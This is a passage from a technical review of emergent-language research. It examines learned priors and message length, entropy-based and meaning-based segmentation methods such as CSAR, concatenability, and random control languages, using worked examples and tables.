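Ueda and Taniguchi prove that maximising the ordinary objective, which has no explicit prior, is the same as maximising an objective with a uniform prior, in which every possible message is equally probable. This is because log *P*(*m*) is the same for every message under a uniform prior, and adding a constant to every reward does not change the direction of training.

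If all messages are equally probable, long messages are more probable as a group because there are more of them. With eight ordinary characters and an end marker, there are 8^(*k* − 1) messages of length *k*. The total for a maximum length of 32 is

1 + 8 + 8² + … + 8³¹ = (8³² − 1)/7,

and 8³¹ of these have the maximum length. That is seven eighths of all messages. Another 11% have length 31, and the average is 31.9.

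A penalty of *α* per character corresponds to a prior in which each message *m* has a probability proportional to *e*^(−*α*|*m*|). The probability of length *k* is then proportional to 8^(*k* − 1) × *e*^(−*αk*). One more character multiplies the number of messages by 8 and the probability of each by *e*^(−*α*), so longer lengths are more probable unless *α* is at least ln 8, or about 2.08.

| Penalty per character | Probability of length *k* + 1 relative to length *k* | Share of probability at length 32 | Mean length |
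|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 87.5% | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 79% | 31.7 |
| 2.08 (ln 8) | 1 | 3% | 16.5 |
| 2.20 (ln 9) | 0.89 | 0.3% | 8.2 |

With a penalty of ln 9 and no maximum length, the prior is exactly random typing on nine equally likely keys, one of which ends the message. Ueda and Taniguchi remark that the penalty, which researchers introduced to model a lazy speaker, may just push the sender towards typing without regard to context. Random typing also obeys Zipf's law of abbreviation, so finding the law under a penalty is weak evidence that the sender is lazy.

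Ueda also worked in the opposite direction, starting from the lengths of human words, which roughly follow a gamma distribution. A prior with that distribution amounts to a penalty proportional to length plus a reward proportional to the logarithm of length, so it discourages both very short and very long messages.

### Does a uniform prior make messages long?

Ueda and Taniguchi write that under a uniform prior, languages "would obviously become unnaturally long". The number of possible messages does not establish this, because a uniform prior adds the same constant to the reward for every message, whether it has one character or 32. Any tendency towards long messages must come from the entropy term.

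The size of that pull can be calculated for 4,096 equally likely objects. Suppose one sender gives each object a unique four-character string and then stops. Another sends the same four characters, then samples the rest of the message from the prior. The table shows each code's KL divergence from the prior in bits.

| Prior | Stops after four characters | Continues at random |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 93.2 | 12 |
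| Penalty of ln 9 per character | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Learned perfectly from the code itself | 12 | 12 |

With a uniform prior, random filler saves 81 bits, the entropy of 27 random characters at 3 bits each. This large saving comes entirely from the entropy of the whole message.

But ordinary training does not reward the entropy of the whole message. The usual bonus rewards the entropy of each choice separately, given the characters already sent, and does not reward a choice for the variety that comes after it. On its own, this bonus would keep all nine characters equally likely, as they are before training, and messages would average about nine characters, not 32. The two entropy terms therefore have quite different effects on message length, although Ueda and Taniguchi, who acknowledge that the terms are not equal, consider them similar enough.

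The 2019 results also fit the explanation poorly. With an alphabet of five, the usual bonus alone would give messages of about five characters, but the trained agents averaged 27. 上田 points out another mismatch, with an alphabet of 40 and a maximum length of 30. The penalty of 0.5 that produced Zipf's law there is far below the turning point of ln 39, or 3.66. It lowers the prior probability of the maximum length only from 97% to 96%, but the agents' average message length fell from 29.4 to 7.2.

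Ueda finds this surprising and wonders whether the agents might already have had a helpful bias towards short messages. He also notes that the penalised prior gives the shorter of any two individual messages a higher probability, by a factor of 1.65 per character. That may be enough to explain the result. If the entropy term is weak, the sender gains by switching from a long message to a shorter one that works equally well, however many other long messages exist.

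A uniform prior also does not explain why the most frequent inputs got the *longest* messages. 上田 acknowledges this and suspects a mixture of causes, including the networks' own biases and the improvised entropy bonus. Ueda and Taniguchi present the prior as an additional interpretation rather than a rebuttal of earlier explanations, which is about as much as the argument supports. The argument is a good reason to choose the prior deliberately, but it is weaker as an explanation of why messages grew.

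### Three objectives compared

Apart from letting messages end early, the main experiment closely followed the earlier boundary tests, with objects of 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 attributes. Ueda and Taniguchi trained the agents with three objectives:

- the new objective, with the learned prior;
- the conventional objective, with the usual entropy bonus;
- an objective of the same form as the new one, but with the fixed prior that corresponds to a penalty of ln 9 per character.

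They ran each objective 16 times for each kind of object, for a total of 240 runs of 20,000 training steps each. This is a clear improvement on the four runs per kind of object in 2022. However, they describe no accuracy cut-off like the earlier study's 99%, so some of the languages may have worked less well than others.

They left out objects with a single attribute because training on them was much slower in preliminary runs. They do not consider this a serious loss, but the new experiment lacks the setting that had most clearly shown the weaknesses of the boundary-finding method.

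To judge the segments, Ueda and Taniguchi ran the boundary-finding algorithm with a threshold of 0 and applied the three criteria from the earlier study:

| Criterion | Conventional objective | Fixed prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| More boundaries per message with more attributes | no | no | yes |
| More distinct segments with more values | no | no | yes |
| Higher topographic similarity over segments than over characters | no | no | no |

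The conventional objective failed even though its sender could end messages early, so variable length alone was not enough. A fixed preference for shorter messages did not help either. The earlier table suggests one reason, which is that the fixed prior gives the end marker a probability of only one in nine at each step, so the penalty for stopping deliberately is about 3 bits higher than for continuing with random symbols. This objective can therefore encourage random filler, which produces false boundaries.

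The learned prior's success on the boundary criterion is unlikely to be luck, because five averages in random order would increase at every step only once in 120 times. The vocabulary criterion adds less evidence than it seems to, because fewer cuts tend to leave more distinct pieces even in meaningless text. Both criteria depend only on the order of the averages, not on whether the number of boundaries matches the one, two, three, five and eleven that a single word per attribute would require.

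The results also depend on the threshold. Ueda and Taniguchi repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the learned prior no longer met the vocabulary criterion. They infer that 0.5 is not an appropriate threshold here. This is somewhat circular, because it uses the criteria to choose which segments to test, when the criteria are meant to test the segments. A threshold of 0 is the most exposed to chance, because it counts even the smallest rises in entropy. But real boundaries can also cause small rises, so the failure at 0.5 does not show that the segments found at 0 were false.

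### Similarity rose, but more for characters

Topographic similarity was higher with the learned prior than with the two baselines, whether measured over characters or segments. But it rose more for characters, so the difference that the third criterion tests remained negative.

Ueda and Taniguchi warn against reading the larger negative difference as a worse result, since both scores improved greatly. They suggest that spelling variation, such as "pa" and "po" for red, partly causes the difference. One could test this by grouping the segments that occur with the same attribute value, treating each group as one word, and calculating the similarity again.

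Some of the failures may not need this explanation. A language with one-character words always fails this test, and one character is enough for each value when attributes have 8, 4 or 2 values. Only objects with 16 or 64 values per attribute need longer words, so they are the fairest test of the criterion.

The rise in similarity over segments is also limited evidence about the boundaries. Ueda and Taniguchi take it as a sign that the segments became more meaningful, but the messages themselves had changed, and similar objects now had more similar spellings. Two messages that share most of their characters will often share some segments even if the cuts are in the wrong places. One could test whether the boundaries contributed anything by cutting the same messages at random, with the same number of cuts in each, and comparing the scores.

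The higher similarity over characters is good evidence that the learned prior made the languages more systematic, and it does not depend on the boundary-finding algorithm.

### Why predictability might produce words

Ueda and Taniguchi explain the better segments by a conflict between reconstruction and surprisal. An object's attributes are independent of each other, so the receiver needs new information for each one, and some characters must be hard to predict. But minimizing surprisal favors characters that are easy to predict. A message made of words can meet both requirements, because the beginning of each word is informative and makes the rest easy to predict. Branching entropy would then fall within words and rise at their boundaries, and the number of rises would grow with the number of attributes.

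They admit in a footnote that this does not fully explain why entropy should rise and fall instead of staying level. They tentatively suggest that a level pattern is only one of countless possible patterns, almost all of them uneven, so training is unlikely to arrive at it. The first version of the paper, *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE* (2023), offered the hypothesis without this reservation. Even if their suggestion is right, it predicts only an uneven pattern and does not explain why the rises should occur between attributes.

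The gap is wider than the footnote suggests, because total surprisal is no lower for messages made of words. The messages "pk", "pm", "tk" and "tm" identify the same four objects as "pako", "pamu", "tiko" and "timu", and both sets have a surprisal of 2 bits per message, as would four arbitrary labels. More generally, a perfectly learned prior gives each message its average probability over all objects, and the KL term is then the mutual information between objects and messages. For 4,096 equally likely objects, this is 12 bits in every unambiguous code, whether compositional or holistic, with or without filler.

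The number of surprises need not match the number of attributes either. An attribute with 64 values carries 6 bits and a choice among eight characters carries at most 3, so a message about two such attributes needs at least four informative characters. Twelve two-valued attributes also carry 12 bits, which the sender could convey in twelve small surprises or four large ones.

If the objective does not favor words, the bias toward them must come from how the networks learn. The receiver's model of messages is never perfect, particularly early in training. It has many chances to learn a string that recurs across messages, but it would have to learn each of a thousand arbitrary labels separately. The sender therefore gets a higher reward for messages built from recurring strings. The sender's design, which represents an object as the sum of one vector per attribute, could help explain why these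 strings correspond to attributes. It cannot explain the difference between the three objectives, since all three were used with the same design. Varying only the size of the receiver's language model would test this account.

加藤, 上田 and 宮尾 (2025), in *メッセージの階層構造を把握するための parsing actionがランダムではないのはなぜか？*, provide some indirect evidence of word-like segments. They used the same objective with receivers that combine the characters of a message in different ways, and kept a tenth of the objects out of training. When the receiver combined characters in their normal order, messages about the unseen objects became more predictable, as did the other messages, so the receiver had evidently learned patterns that different messages share. When it combined them in random order, messages about unseen objects became less predictable as training went on, which suggests that it was memorising. Words would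 be expected to produce shared patterns, but the patterns could also be something looser, such as a tendency to begin messages with the same few characters.

加藤 and colleagues also discarded runs in which *β* had not reached 0.95 by the end of training. The schedule therefore does not always bring surprisal to full weight, so agents trained with the same nominal objective can end up with different weights on it.

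Imperfect learning may also explain the results on word length. In an appendix, Ueda and Taniguchi repeated the 2019 experiment with alphabets of 5 to 40 characters and 32 runs. With the learned prior, frequent inputs tended to get shorter messages even without an explicit penalty for length, at least for moderate alphabet sizes. Under a perfect model of the messages, predictable filler would add no surprisal, so the sender would have no reason to be brief. An untrained model, however, assigns all characters about equal probability, so each extra character adds about the logarithm of the alphabet size to the surprisal. Messages may therefore become short because extra characters add surprisal until the receiver has learned to predict them.

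### Longer messages can have more boundaries

Message length could also explain the main result, because longer messages give the algorithm more places to put a false boundary. Ueda and Taniguchi report the number of boundaries per message but not the average message length for each kind of object. If messages about more attributes were longer, false boundaries alone could have met the boundary criterion.

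Such a difference in length is quite plausible. With one segment per attribute, the shortest code needs four characters for two attributes of 64 values and twelve characters for twelve attributes of two values. In the second case, each character would be a word. The messages would then be longer because there are more attributes to encode, and the number of boundaries would still be little evidence of whether the algorithm had put them in the right places.

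The vocabulary criterion could be met even if the algorithm found no boundaries in the messages about two attributes. Each whole message would then count as a segment, and an unambiguous language would have 4,096 distinct segments, when 128 words would be enough. The criterion requires only that there be more segments when attributes have more values.

Comparing with the conventional objective does not remove the problem either. In the 2019 experiments, conventional agents wrote messages close to the maximum length regardless of the input. If they did so here, their messages had about the same number of possible boundaries for every kind of object, so length could not produce an increase. The learned prior might then have succeeded only because its messages were not all close to the maximum length.

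Besides dividing the number of boundaries by the number of possible positions, one could shuffle the characters within each message and run the algorithm again. Shuffling preserves the length of every message and the frequency of every character but destroys any words. If the shuffled messages showed the same increase in boundaries, the increase would not be evidence of segments. Ueda and Taniguchi have released their code, so other researchers could retrain the agents and run this test.

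A run with fixed length would be more informative still. The experiments so far fill three of the four combinations of message format and objective:

| | Conventional objective | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | failed all three criteria | not tested |
| Variable length | failed all three criteria | met two of three |

The surprisal explanation does not depend on the end marker, so if it is correct, a learned prior should also help when every message has 32 characters. All messages would then have the same number of possible boundaries. If the number of boundaries still increased with the number of attributes, the cause would be the learned prior, not message length. If the increase disappeared, either the agents need variable length to form words, or the earlier increase came only from longer messages.

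## Finding segments through their meanings, 2022 to 2025

The boundary-finding algorithm that Ueda and Taniguchi used takes only the messages as input, so it cannot distinguish languages that have the same messages but different units of meaning. A method that is also given each message's meaning can distinguish them. If "ab" occurs in every message about a red object and in no other message, it is a candidate for "red" whether or not branching entropy rises after it.

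A method that uses meanings needs the objects that the messages described, as well as the messages themselves. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) collects 73 sets of messages from earlier experiments, but it stores each message as a list of numbers without its object, so the collection supports only form-only methods. A match between segments and attributes is also weaker evidence when the method uses the objects. If the entropy-based segments had matched the attributes, that would have been a discovery, because the algorithm did not use the attributes. A method that searches for strings matching the attributes will find some in almost any data, so its matches need a separate check.

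### Messages about one entity and about two

*The Emergence of Argument Structure in Artificial Languages* (Bosc and Vincent, 2022) tests for reusable units without dividing messages into segments. Its agents describe events taken from annotated English sentences, such as "the company sold a portion of secured notes". An event consists of a relation (selling) and one or more entities. Each entity has a role, such as agent or patient, and 18 features, including whether it caused the event.

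The sender sees the whole event and knows which entities are hidden from the receiver. The receiver sees the relation and sometimes part of the rest, and has to reconstruct what is hidden. An event with two entities gives three tasks (hiding the first, the second, or both), so the same sender describes each entity alone and both together. Describing only the hidden entity is like answering "John" when somebody asks who broke the window.

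This only works if the sender leaves out what the receiver can already see. Bosc and Vincent used an end marker, a maximum length of eight and a penalty for each character. Messages then averaged 4.19 characters for one hidden entity, 5.24 for two and 5.89 for three. Without the penalty, every message had the maximum length, even though the sender could have ended it earlier. With a fixed length of eight, a message about one entity would include filler, and joining two such messages would give 16 characters, most of them useless.

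Bosc (2022), in *Varying Meaning Complexity to Explain and Measure Compositionality*, argues more generally that researchers can observe compositionality only if meanings vary in complexity, an idea that goes back to De Beule and Bergen (2006).

Bosc and Vincent call their measure concatenability. Let *m*₁ be the message when only the first entity is hidden, *m*₂ the message when only the second is hidden, and *m*\* the message when both are. Let *l*(*m*) be the receiver's loss after message *m*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct event. The receiver's concatenability is the average over events of

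*l*(*m*\*) − min(*l*(*m*₁*m*₂), *l*(*m*₂*m*₁)).

It is zero if simply joining the two short messages, in the better order, informs the receiver as well as the sender's own message does. It is negative if joining them works less well. The sender's concatenability compares probabilities instead. If *u*(*m*) is the logarithm of the probability that the sender would produce *m* when both entities are hidden, it is the average of

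max(*u*(*m*₁*m*₂), *u*(*m*₂*m*₁)) − *u*(*m*\*).

The experiment compared two designs. In the object-centric design, the networks process each entity as one unit with its features. In the flat design, they process all features of all entities as one long list. The averages come from 100 runs, after Bosc and Vincent discarded 36 whose messages averaged less than one character or more than six.

| | Flat design | Object-centric design |
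|---|---|---|
| Receiver's concatenability | −6.1 | −3.2 |
| Sender's concatenability | −29 | −26 |
| Receiver's loss with two hidden entities | 16 | 14 |

A value of −3.2 means that the receiver typically assigns the correct event a probability about 25 times lower when it gets the joined messages than when it gets the sender's own message. In the flat design, the probability is about 450 times lower. Bosc and Vincent write that the object-centric design improves both kinds of concatenability, but only the receiver's improvement is statistically significant. In both designs, the sender would almost never produce the joined messages.

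The average lengths also support this. Joining two messages about single entities, each about four characters long, gives a message of about eight characters. The sender's own messages about two entities are only one character longer than those about one, so it evidently shortens the parts when it combines them.

Sample messages from two languages with relatively high concatenability show this. In one language, the sender used "24 79 25" for one entity, "105 16 105" for another and "105 79 24" for both. In the second, the sender used "105 47" and "34 34" for the same two entities separately and "34 47" for both. Characters from the single-entity messages recur in the messages for both entities, but no single-entity message appears there whole.

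This is good evidence of partial reuse, and it cannot result from wrongly placed boundaries because there are none. However, a receiver that ignored all messages would have the same loss after each of them, and so a perfect concatenability of zero, which means the score is meaningful only when the agents also communicate well. The score also doesn't show what is inside the message for a single entity. That entity may have 18 features, and the message may contain no words for any of them.

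One could use the same design to look for words by letting the sender sometimes describe only an object's colour and sometimes both its colour and shape. Bosc and Vincent considered this and thought it unrealistic, since people usually see colour and shape at once. That is a fair objection to the design as a model of human communication, but the design would still test very directly whether agents have a word for "red".

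### Association between strings and meanings

Concatenability tests whether parts recombine but does not list them. In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) took a step towards such a list while looking for references to spatial position. They used normalised pointwise mutual information to segment messages and match the segments to meanings. For a string *f* and a meaning *m*, this is log [*p*(*f*, *m*) / (*p*(*f*) *p*(*m*))] divided by −log *p*(*f*, *m*). The first logarithm measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and the normalised score reaches its maximum of 1 when they only ever occur together.

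Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, built on this to obtain a whole dictionary. Their algorithm is called CSAR, for "count, select, ablate, repeat". Its input is a list of messages, each with a set of basic meanings such as {red, square}. Its output is a list of morphemes, which Boldt and Mortensen define as minimal pairs of a form and a meaning. It works as follows:

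1. List every uninterrupted string in the messages as a possible form, and every non-empty subset of the meanings as a possible meaning.
2. Count how often each form and each meaning occur in the same message, and give each pair a weight.
3. Add the pair with the highest weight to the dictionary.
4. Remove that form and that meaning from every message where they occur together.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when no forms or no meanings are left.

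The number of candidate pairs grows quickly. A message of ten characters contains up to 55 different strings, and an object with four attributes has 15 subsets of meanings, so a single message can have up to 825 pairs.

The weight is the mutual information between whether the form is in the message and whether the meaning is in the object. It is also high for a form and a meaning that never occur together, because the presence of one predicts the absence of the other. Such pairs leave nothing to remove in step 4, so the example below ignores them.

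A stricter method looks for forms only at fixed positions. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) group messages by the value of an attribute and find the positions where every message in a group has the same character. They then discard positions where that character is the same for all groups. This suits codes that reserve a position for each attribute. But an extra character near the front of one message shifts everything after it, so the method can miss a word that CSAR would still find.

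### Two rounds by hand

The three-letter language that misled the entropy method makes a good test. Its words are "ab" for red, "ca" for blue, "bc" for square and "cb" for circle, so the messages are "abbc" (red square), "abcb" (red circle), "cabc" (blue square) and "cacb" (blue circle). These are some of the starting weights:

| Form | Messages containing it | Meaning | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
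| ca | cabc, cacb | blue | 1 |
| cb | abcb, cacb | circle | 1 |
| abbc | abbc | red and square | 0.81 |
| ab | abbc, abcb, cabc | red | 0.31 |
| bc | abbc, abcb, cabc | square | 0.31 |
| a | all four | any | 0 |

"Ca" occurs in both messages about blue objects and in no others, so it gives the full bit of information about whether the object is blue. "Ab" has a lower weight because it also occurs in "cabc", across the boundary between "ca" and "bc".

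In the first round, "ca" and "cb" tie. CSAR breaks ties in favour of the higher starting weight, then the form with fewer entries in the dictionary so far, then the longer form, then the smaller meaning. None of these separates the two here, so suppose it takes "ca" for blue. Removing them leaves:

- abbc: red, square
- abcb: red, circle
- bc: square
- cb: circle

The entropy method had cut "cabc" after "cab". CSAR has cut it after "ca", which is correct.

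In the second round, "cb" and circle still occur in exactly the same messages and still have a weight of 1 bit. Removing them leaves "abbc" for a red square, "ab" for red, "bc" for square and one empty message, so the other two words, "ab" and "bc", now each appear on their own.

CSAR still makes a mistake in the third round. Reducing "cabc" to "bc" has removed the misleading "ab", so "ab" now matches red perfectly. Its weight would rise to 1 bit, but Boldt and Mortensen do not allow weights to rise, to keep out false correlations that appear late. "Ab" therefore stays at 0.31 bits, and the whole message "abbc", as a name for red squares, has the highest weight at 0.81 bits. CSAR adds "abbc" to the dictionary first, then finds "ab" and "bc" in what remains. The dictionary has the four correct words and one false one, "abbc".

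The danger is greatest in small sets of messages. With 256 equally common objects, the weight of a whole message as a name for its object falls to 0.037 bits, while a perfect word for one of four colours has 0.81. Pointwise mutual information favours rare pairs, which may be why Boldt and Mortensen got better results with ordinary mutual information. In the earlier example, the pointwise measure would give "abbc" 2 bits and "ca" only 1, so whole messages would enter the dictionary first.

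### Languages with a known dictionary

Boldt and Mortensen measured how many mistakes CSAR makes by testing it on artificial languages, which they generated from dictionaries written by a program. The basic version has four attributes with four values each. They varied many features, including synonyms, ambiguous forms, forms of up to four characters, random word order, meaningless extra characters, and the number of messages (50 or 500). They tested nearly all combinations, with three random versions of each.

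They scored the dictionaries with F1, a kind of average of precision and recall. The exact version counts an entry only if its form and meaning are both right. The fuzzy version gives an entry partial credit based on how well it matches the closest correct entry. In the worked example, the false entry "abbc" gets half a point because its meaning shares one of two parts, red, with the correct entry "ab". The whole dictionary would score 0.89 with exact F1 and 0.95 with fuzzy F1.

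| Method | Exact F1, form and meaning | Fuzzy F1, form and meaning | Exact F1, form only | Fuzzy F1, form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAR | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| IBM Model 1 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| IBM Model 3 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Morfessor | – | – | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Byte-pair encoding | – | – | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Unigram language model | – | – | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Whole messages as entries | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

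The IBM models come from machine translation, where they match words in one language to words in another. Morfessor is a program that finds morphemes in human languages from spelling alone. The unigram language model starts with a large vocabulary and drops the least useful pieces.

CSAR is clearly the best at finding forms together with their meanings. Its errors are mostly near misses, such as a correct entry with one character too many. The IBM models more often add entries that should not exist. When only the forms are scored, CSAR's advantage over Morfessor is small, so in these languages the meanings help much more with translating segments than with finding them. However, the form-only scores exclude the languages with meaningless extra characters, because a method without access to meanings cannot identify such characters as noise.

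CSAR's scores fell most when the set of messages was small, when forms overlapped, or when the language was non-compositional. The three-letter language has the first two problems. The generated languages also appear tidier than real emergent ones, since their meaningless characters are not described as forming the long runs of one repeated character that are very common in agents' messages.

### English words, captions and translations

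Boldt and Mortensen also ran CSAR on human language, mainly to check whether the results looked sensible. With English words as messages and their known morphemes as meanings, CSAR found "fire", the prefix "re-" and the past-tense ending "-ed". Some entries were slightly off, such as "heartb" for "heart", and a few of the lowest-weighted ones were wrong, such as a final "s" for "boy". With English sentences as messages and their German translations as meanings, it matched "and" with "und" and "Member States" with the single word "Mitgliedstaaten".

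The most instructive case uses captions of photographs, with a list of the labelled objects in each picture as the meaning. Most of the entries with the highest weights were right, including both "bicycle" and "bike" for bicycles. But CSAR matched "snow" with skis, "street" with a car and "bathroom" with a sink. Snow was evidently not among the labels. CSAR can only choose from the meanings it receives, so it matches a word that has no proper label with something that tends to be in the same picture. A reader who knows English sees the mistake at once, but nobody could see it in an emergent language.

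### What CSAR found in agents' messages

Boldt and Mortensen applied CSAR to languages from five signaling games. In two of them, the sender saw a list of attributes, either four attributes with four values each or eight true-or-false properties. The other three used ShapeWorld, a program that draws coloured shapes. In these games, the sender had to indicate one picture, a set of pictures with something in common, or a concept that the receiver would see in different pictures. The alphabet had 32 characters, and messages could be up to ten characters long in the first two games and eight in the ShapeWorld games. Boldt and Mortensen removed the end markers from the messages before applying CSAR.

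| Game | Entries in dictionary | Characters per form | Basic meanings per entry | Synonymy (bits) | Polysemy (bits) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Eight properties | 156 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| One picture | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| Set of pictures | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
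| Concept | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Synonymy is the entropy of the forms for a given meaning, and polysemy is the entropy of the meanings for a given form. A synonymy of 1.52 bits corresponds to about three equally common forms per meaning. The averages give more weight to entries that CSAR removed from more messages.

Boldt and Mortensen draw three conclusions. Forms often have more than one character, so it is unsafe to treat every character as a word. Synonymy is higher than polysemy, which they attribute to training, because ambiguity lowers the agents' reward and synonymy does not. Most entries have a single basic meaning, which suggests a fair amount of compositionality.

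The first conclusion is a valid warning, but it isn't evidence of double articulation. In the game with four attributes, each of the first fifteen entries in the dictionary is a single character or one character repeated, such as "27 27" or "17 17 17". A repeated character is more like a drawn-out vowel than the rearranged sounds of "cat" and "act". The agents also had little need to combine different characters, since 32 characters are enough to give each of the 16 attribute values its own.

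The method may produce some of the high synonymy. There are thousands of possible strings and only a few basic meanings, so false entries would also tend to give each meaning many forms.

Compositionality is the most doubtful of the three. In the game with four attributes, a compositional code would need only 16 words, while a code with an arbitrary label for each object would need 4⁴ = 256. CSAR found 223 entries, which is much closer to 256, although many are rare. The game with one picture has the fewest basic meanings per entry, which should make it the most compositional, yet its topographic similarity is almost zero. The first six entries in its dictionary are all the character "29", which supposedly means ellipse, gray, green, rectangle, triangle and white.

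More likely, those agents were talking about something other than colour and shape, which are all that the meanings given to CSAR contain. The pictures also differ in the size and position of the shape, as Boldt and Mortensen mention in describing the ShapeWorld games. When the receiver looks for the very same picture, position may be enough to find it. CSAR would then treat position words the way it treated "snow".

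Morfessor segments the same messages very differently. In the three ShapeWorld games it found between 1,565 and 2,920 forms averaging about seven or eight characters, which is nearly the length of a whole message. With four attributes it found 94 forms, fewer than half as many as CSAR. Boldt and Mortensen rightly say that nobody can tell which method is better without knowing the true morphemes.

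### Descriptions, early choices and chance

CSAR depends on the researcher having already divided the world into the right basic meanings, which Boldt and Mortensen state as an assumption of the task. They also note that a set of meanings cannot express relations between its members. For example, {green, not, yellow} does not show whether "not" applies to green or to yellow. A set does fully describe an attribute-value object, so the remaining risk for these objects is that the agents may group the values differently from the researcher.

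The algorithm also never revises a choice, as the false entry "abbc" illustrates. Boldt and Mortensen tried searching through different orders of selection, but it took far too long. They suggest borrowing from Morfessor and the IBM models, which revise their results repeatedly. The entries with the highest weights are the most reliable, so one can stop the process early and keep only those. When a form occurs twice in a message, CSAR tries to remove the copy that is less likely to be part of another morpheme.

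Chance matches between strings and meanings are the harder problem. Besides forbidding weights to rise, Boldt and Mortensen ignored very rare pairs in some of the larger data sets, but this may not be enough. A purely holistic language might describe 256 objects with four attributes, using a random string of ten characters from an alphabet of 32 for each object. The correct dictionary would have 256 whole messages, each with a weight of 0.037 bits. But a two-character string that happened to occur in only two messages, about objects that share three of their four values, would have a weight of 0.050 bits as a name for those three values. By a rough calculation, there would be about a dozen such strings. CSAR would enter them before any of the correct labels, making the language look more compositional than it is.

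A larger set of messages does not necessarily help. The 10,000 records for the four-attribute game describe only 256 different objects. If the sender always uses the same message for an object, each chance match between a segment and a meaning appears about 39 times as often. Shuffling the objects among the distinct messages and running CSAR again would show how many entries arise by chance, and how much meaning they seem to have.

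Another way to check a dictionary is to communicate with it. In *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, Boldt and Mortensen (2026) built simple rule-based agents that produce and interpret messages using only the morphemes an algorithm had found, and had them play the communication game with the original neural agents. This worked well, so the dictionaries contain real information about how the neural agents communicate. When they disabled parts of the procedure, they found that the languages use both repetition and the order of morphemes to carry meaning. Repeated characters are therefore not always filler, and "7" and "7 7" may be different words.

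They also found that normalised pointwise mutual information between the forms and meanings in a dictionary predicted the rule-based agents' success better than topographic similarity did. Success in the game is much stronger evidence for a dictionary than a good match with the data it was built from. The evidence would be stronger still if the agents succeeded on combinations of attributes missing from those data, because an agent using a phrasebook of memorised whole messages could also do well on familiar objects.

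## Checking segmentation methods on languages with known structure, 2025 and 2026

Segmentation methods return segments even for meaningless input, so it helps to test them on messages known to contain words and on messages known to contain none. Boldt and Mortensen ran CSAR on languages built from a known dictionary before they applied it to agents. Gilberti and colleagues have since tested methods that use only the messages, and some of their test languages are random.

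### Random, shuffled and hand-made controls in 2020

The idea of a random control dates back at least to *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020), which looked for grammar in messages about pictures of coloured shapes. The researchers trained three pairs of agents for each combination of alphabet size (6, 13 or 27 characters) and maximum message length (3, 5 or 10 characters). The sender could stop early, but its messages typically ran to the limit.

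Van der Wal and colleagues then used programs that infer a grammar from unlabelled text, and compared each emergent language with three others of similar size. The first consisted of random messages, and the second of the agents' own messages with the characters in each one shuffled. The third came from a simple grammar that the researchers wrote themselves to check whether the programs could recover it, and the better program did.

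The emergent languages differed from the random and shuffled ones when messages had ten characters, but not when they had three or five. The lack of difference is unsurprising in the smallest setting, where one pair of agents used 181 of the 216 possible strings, leaving almost no pattern for a form-only method to detect. With ten characters and an alphabet of 13, the grammar inferred from the agents' messages took about 93,000 bits to write down, compared with 560,000 for the shuffled messages, 1.6 million for the random ones, and about 290 for the hand-written language. The agents' messages therefore had some regular order, but far less than even a simple grammar produces.

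The significance tests are somewhat lenient because they compare three runs with a single random set and ignore how much random sets vary. Van der Wal and colleagues also found hardly any classes of interchangeable characters, and suggested that the characters might be closer to letters than to words. They recommended using a program to group characters into larger units before looking for grammar.

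Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, similarly tested seven measures of compositionality on nine codes they had written for 25 colours and 25 shapes, including a random code and a holistic one. Nearly all the measures gave high scores to the simplest compositional code and low scores to the random and holistic ones. But most also gave low scores to codes with more complicated rules, such as those where the meaning of one part depends on another, as "good" means different things in "good cook" and "good climber".

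### Byte-pair encoding and a ratio for judging segments

Gilberti and colleagues compared the entropy-based algorithm, with a threshold of 0, with byte-pair encoding. In the string "bebecbebe", the pair "be" occurs four times, more than any other, so byte-pair encoding merges it first, giving be|be|c|be|be. The pair "be" + "be" now occurs twice, and merging it gives bebe|c|bebe. No pair now occurs more than once, so the process ends.

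Stopping after the first merge would have produced the word "be", while continuing would have produced "bebe". Gilberti and colleagues used two stopping points: a vocabulary of 96 units, about twice the 47 or 48 attribute values in their games, and full compression, with as many merges as possible.

Neither method takes meaning into account, so the researchers tested separately whether the segments meant anything. They used bag-of-symbols disentanglement, a score that is high when the number of times a unit occurs is much more informative about one attribute than about any other. They divided the score for segments by the score for single characters, and took a ratio above 1 as a sign of meaningful segments longer than one character.

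Suppose red is "ab", blue is "bc", square is "ac" and circle is "bb", so that the four messages are "abac", "abbb", "bcac" and "bcbb". The letter "a" occurs once in the word for red and once in the word for square, so its count is equally informative about colour and shape, and it scores 0. The letter "c" scores 0 for the same reason, since it occurs once in the words for blue and square. The letter "b" occurs once in each colour word and twice in "bb", so its count depends only on the shape, and it scores 1. The average for characters is therefore 1/3. Each of the four words occurs with exactly one attribute value and scores 1, so the ratio of the word average to the character average is 3.

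In a small alphabet, most characters have to occur in several words, so character scores should be low. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* includes a similar example, a hand-made language that expresses both attributes with perfect regularity but uses some of the same characters for both. It scores only 0.42.

A language can have words without a ratio above 1, though. In the language of "pako" and "timu", every letter belongs to only one word, so characters and words both score 1 and the ratio is 1.

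### Six artificial codes

To see how the ratio behaves, Gilberti and colleagues generated codes for objects with three attributes, in eight random versions each:

- Concatenative codes put one uninterrupted unit after another, as in abc + hij + xyz = "abchijxyz".
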